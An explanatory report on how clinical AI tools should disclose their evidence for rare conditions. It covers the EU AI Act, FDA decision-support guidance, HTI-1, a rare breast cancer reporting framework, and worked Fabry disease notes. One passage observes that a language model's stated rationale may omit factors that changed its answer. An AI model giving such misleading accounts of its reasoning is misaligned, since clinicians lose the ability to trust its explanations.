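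Article 13 may never apply directly to medical devices. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed exempting them from the Act's high-risk requirements while keeping the power to adopt specific rules later, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine*. On 3 December 2026, the European Parliament's public health committee voted 28 to 3, with 6 abstentions, to support removing overlapping requirements. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that the committee wants the Commission to propose rules tailored to AI devices, and wants hospitals to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices. The full Parliament was due to vote in mid-December, before negotiations with the member states.

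Article 86 of the Act gives a right to an explanation to the person affected by a decision, not to the clinician. The European Commission's *Article 86* limits this right to systems listed in Annex III, which includes emergency patient triage but not diagnostic tools that are high-risk only because they are medical devices. A patient with this right can ask the hospital what role the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were. The hospital could answer both fully without revealing that nobody had tested the system on patients with the same condition.

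Article 86 began to apply on 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. But the Act's rules for classifying Annex III systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so it is unclear how much patients can use the right before then.

Under a 2016 US law, some decision-support software does not count as a medical device. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (current version 29 January 2026) gives the Food and Drug Administration's interpretation of this exemption. One condition, which the law firm Hooper Lundy quotes from the statute, is that the software must be intended to let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify.

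The law firm Frier Levitt lists what FDA recommends that developers disclose to meet the review condition: the intended use, the patient population, the required inputs and a plain-language account of how they developed and validated the algorithm. Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* adds that the software should show relevant information about the patient, including what is unknown. A developer who followed this advice carefully would give clinicians much of what they need for a rare condition. But the advice describes how to qualify for an exemption and doesn't give clinicians a general right to this information. It also doesn't include a recommendation to report results for each medical condition.

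The exemption is also unlikely to cover the sepsis score. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), FDA holds that clinicians may be unable to review the basis for a recommendation if the software is intended for time-critical decisions. The agency has not defined "time-critical". Clinicians who lack experience with a disease can have the same difficulty even without time pressure.

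FDA also relaxed its approach to software that offers only one recommendation. Hooper Lundy reports that the agency will not enforce device requirements against such software when only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This makes sense when the software covers all the realistic options, but software that covers only common diseases may find a single appropriate answer because it cannot consider a rare one.

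A separate American rule, the health department's HTI-1, covers AI supplied with electronic health records. Since January 2025, it has required developers of certified record systems to give users access to 31 "source attributes" of the predictive tools they supply. These include warnings about unsuitable uses, descriptions of how the developers built and tested the tool, and measures of validity and fairness. Developers can mark some attributes, such as results from external data, as unavailable. The list doesn't include results in rare conditions, so a developer can comply with overall figures. In December 2025, the department proposed a further rule, HTI-5, that would remove these disclosure requirements. Hospitals that want the information would be safer asking for it in their purchase contracts.

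### A framework for rare breast cancers

Researchers can report much more than the law requires. Alshreef's framework, published in July 2026, is one of the most detailed proposals for doing so. It covers breast cancers that are uncommon because of tissue type, genetics or the patient's sex. Alshreef uses the usual threshold for rare cancers, fewer than 6 new cases per 100,000 people a year. This is not directly comparable with the European limit of 1 in 2,000, which counts everyone living with the disease rather than new diagnoses.

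Under the framework, researchers report the number of patients with each subtype and the number of events, which are the outcomes the model has to predict. A study of 200 patients with a rare cancer contains very little evidence about predicting relapse if only six of them relapsed. Researchers also give confidence intervals and report sensitivity, calibration and errors separately for each subtype wherever they can. If a subtype has too few patients for this, they have to say so and not present the pooled result as evidence for every subtype.

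For models that cover several subtypes, Alshreef also recommends a confusion matrix, a table showing which diagnoses the model gave to patients with each true diagnosis. Suppose a model correctly identifies 80 of 88 patients with inflammatory breast cancer but only four of 12 with secretory carcinoma. Its pooled accuracy is 84%. The matrix might show that the model classified seven of the eight missed secretory carcinomas as ordinary ductal carcinoma. A pathologist would then know to double-check the model's diagnoses of ordinary ductal carcinoma, which is more useful than knowing only that the model performs poorly on secretory carcinoma.

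Independent test data may not exist for the rarest cancers. Alshreef suggests testing on later patients from the same hospital, testing on each hospital in a group after training on the others, or following new cases through a registry. These are weaker than a fully independent test, so researchers should label their claims accordingly, for example as "exploratory" or "externally validated". Artificial patients can help with training, but researchers should never count them as test cases.

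The framework also covers how hospitals use a tool. The tool's documentation should list the subtypes nobody has tested it on, much as a drug label lists contraindications. The hospital should define when it expects clinicians to override the tool, such as when its output conflicts with other evidence or the patient is outside the tested population. The hospital should also record disagreements between clinicians and the tool so that later reviewers can learn from them. For a disease with two new patients a year, this record could eventually become the best available evidence. Alshreef also wants patients to help decide how much risk and uncertainty is acceptable.

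The framework is one researcher's proposal, and no trial has shown that it leads to better decisions. Some of its measures also need more patients than the rarest subtypes have. With 12 patients, for instance, a calibration curve would mostly reflect chance. The reporting checklist has 22 items, which is reasonable for a journal or a hospital committee, but a doctor with a patient waiting needs a much shorter selection.

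### Statements that evidence can support

Five kinds of statement are usually possible even when there are few patients, and each has its own weakness.

| What the clinician is told | Where the information comes from | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| How many patients with this condition were in the tests | The developer's test records | Twelve patients from two families provide less evidence than twelve unrelated patients |
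| How many of them the tool got right, with an interval | The same tests | The interval allows for chance, but not for unusually obvious cases |
| Whether the tool can suggest this condition at all | Its labels, case gallery or disease database | A tool may be able to suggest a condition but almost never do so |
| Which findings match the condition and which do not | The patient's record and published descriptions | The description may come from only a few patients |
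| Which test would confirm or exclude the condition | Clinical guidelines and specialists | The best test may depend on the patient |

The number of patients with the condition who were tested is worth reporting, even when it is zero. A developer can find it by searching the test records, without doing any research, and can then tell clinicians, for example, "Nobody has tested this score in people with Fabry disease." If the records do not identify patients with the condition, the developer should say that the number is unknown.

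It is easy to check whether a classifier with fixed labels can output a given condition. This matters most when the condition is not among the labels, because the doctor then knows that its absence from the results is not evidence that the patient doesn't have it. A language model has no fixed list of labels, so its developers could instead report whether it ever suggested the condition in tests.

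A blood test for the missing enzyme usually confirms or rules out Fabry disease in men. Women need a genetic test because they can have the disease with normal enzyme levels. A tool that recommended the enzyme test for everyone could falsely reassure women with the disease, who are already harder to diagnose.

Developers can also measure false alarms quite precisely, because they need only patients without the condition. A hospital may have only 12 patients with Fabry disease, but it can easily find 1,000 patients with thickened heart muscle from other causes and count how often the tool wrongly suggests Fabry disease.

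### Statements that usually go too far

There is rarely enough evidence to give a precise probability that the tool is right about one patient with a rare condition. Any such probability comes from a group of comparable patients, and there are usually too few of them. A precise figure may be reasonable if the patient has a finding that almost never occurs without the disease and the base rate is known. Otherwise, it is better to report the tool's results for a named group and let the clinician consider how the patient differs from it.

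It is usually impossible to give a complete causal account of a clinical AI system's output. Nobody can fully trace how a large neural network reached its answer, and a language model's rationale may omit factors that changed the answer. A simple points score is an exception because anyone can add up the points, though this explains only the score, not the cause of the patient's illness.

Developers can often avoid making false claims about a model by describing the patient instead. For example, they can replace "The tool suggested Fabry disease because of the thickened heart muscle," which may be wrong about what caused the model's output, with "This patient has thickened heart muscle and protein in the urine, which both occur in Fabry disease." A doctor can check the second statement against the record.

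### A sample note

Suppose an invented tool reads hospital records and lists five possible diagnoses. In tests, it listed the right diagnosis for eight of 12 patients with Fabry disease, a 95% interval of about 35% to 90%. For a 48-year-old man with thickened heart muscle, the note beside its list might read:

> Fabry disease is one of five suggestions for this patient. The matching findings are thickened heart muscle, protein in the urine and burning pain in the feet, but high blood pressure could also explain the thickened heart muscle. The record has no information about sweating or family history. We tested the tool on 12 patients with Fabry disease, all from specialist clinics, and it listed the disease for 8 of them (95% interval about 35% to 90%). It also listed the disease for 5 in every 100 heart patients who did not have it. These figures are not the chance that this patient has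 Fabry disease. The next step is to measure alpha-galactosidase A activity in the blood or, if the patient is a woman, to order a genetic test instead.

A less careful developer might replace all of this with "Fabry disease: 94% confident". The 94% could be the model's output score, which nobody has checked for this disease, or the tool's accuracy across all patients. If the tool was right about 9,400 of 10,000 patients, including eight of the 12 with Fabry disease, its overall accuracy was 94%. If it had missed all 12, the figure would have been 93.92%, which still rounds to 94%, so the doctor couldn't tell from this number whether the tool was useful for Fabry disease.

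The sample note includes a warning about the chance of disease because "8 of 12" measures only sensitivity, and the chance also depends on false alarms and the base rate. Suppose 1 in 100 heart clinic patients with thickened heart muscle has Fabry disease. Of 1,000 such patients, the tool would correctly list the disease for about seven and wrongly list it for about 50, so about 12% of the suggestions would be right. If the tool's true sensitivity is anywhere between 35% and 90%, that share would be between about 7% and 15%. A clinic that knows its own base rate could add this estimate to the note and say that it applies to its patients as a group.

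The woman with Fabry disease needs a different note, because her diagnosis is known and the question is whether she has sepsis:

> Nobody has tested this sepsis score in people with Fabry disease. The score uses creatinine, which Fabry disease can raise permanently. This patient's usual creatinine is 150. A low score is not enough to rule out sepsis.

It contains no performance figures, but it identifies the input most likely to mislead and gives her doctor something to compare that input with.

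### The cost of telling clinicians more

Even at 20 seconds per note, a doctor who sees 40 AI outputs a day would spend more than 13 minutes reading notes. Haas and colleagues concluded from their interviews that no single explanation met clinicians' needs, and they recommend layers, with a quick overview first and more detail for those who want it. In the note about Fabry disease, the first layer could contain the suggestion, the matching findings and the next step. The test results could go in the second layer, but any reason to distrust the output should stay in the first, because a busy doctor may never open the second.

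Doctors also learn to ignore warnings that appear too often. If rare conditions are as common among a hospital's 1,000 inpatients as in the general population (3.5% to 5.9%), 35 to 59 of them would have one. If five AI tools each displayed one warning a day for each of these patients, staff would see 175 to 295 warnings daily. Most would be true but of little use, since a rare skin disease, for example, may not affect anything that a sepsis model measures.

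Hospitals could display a prominent warning only when a condition is known to affect an input that matters to the model. Specialists would have to write these warnings, but a few hundred short entries could cover most of the people affected, because relatively few rare conditions account for most patients. Someone would also have to check the entries against each model's inputs. Hospitals would need a reliable way to find these patients in their records, which diagnostic codes often don't provide.

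Honest reporting can also make a useful tool look bad. A hospital that compares "8 of 12, interval 35% to 90%" with a competitor's "94% accurate" may buy the competitor's product, even if the competitor never tested it on anyone with Fabry disease. Developers therefore have little incentive to be candid. Purchasers could remove this disadvantage by asking every developer for the same figures and assuming that no patients were tested when a figure is missing.

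A note full of limitations could also lead doctors to dismiss more good suggestions. The orthopaedic physicians who used Claude rejected many correct diagnoses after a warning that its suggestions might be wrong. Nobody has tested how the sample note affects decisions. A trial could compare it with a percentage alone.

A doctor who saw only a wide interval and four misses out of 12 might skip a test that is well worth ordering. A note could reduce this risk by including the cost of following the suggestion as well as its chance of being right. At the heart clinic, where about 12% of the tool's suggestions are correct, doctors would test eight or nine patients for each case they found. If a blood test costs $100, each diagnosis of a treatable disease would cost about $840.
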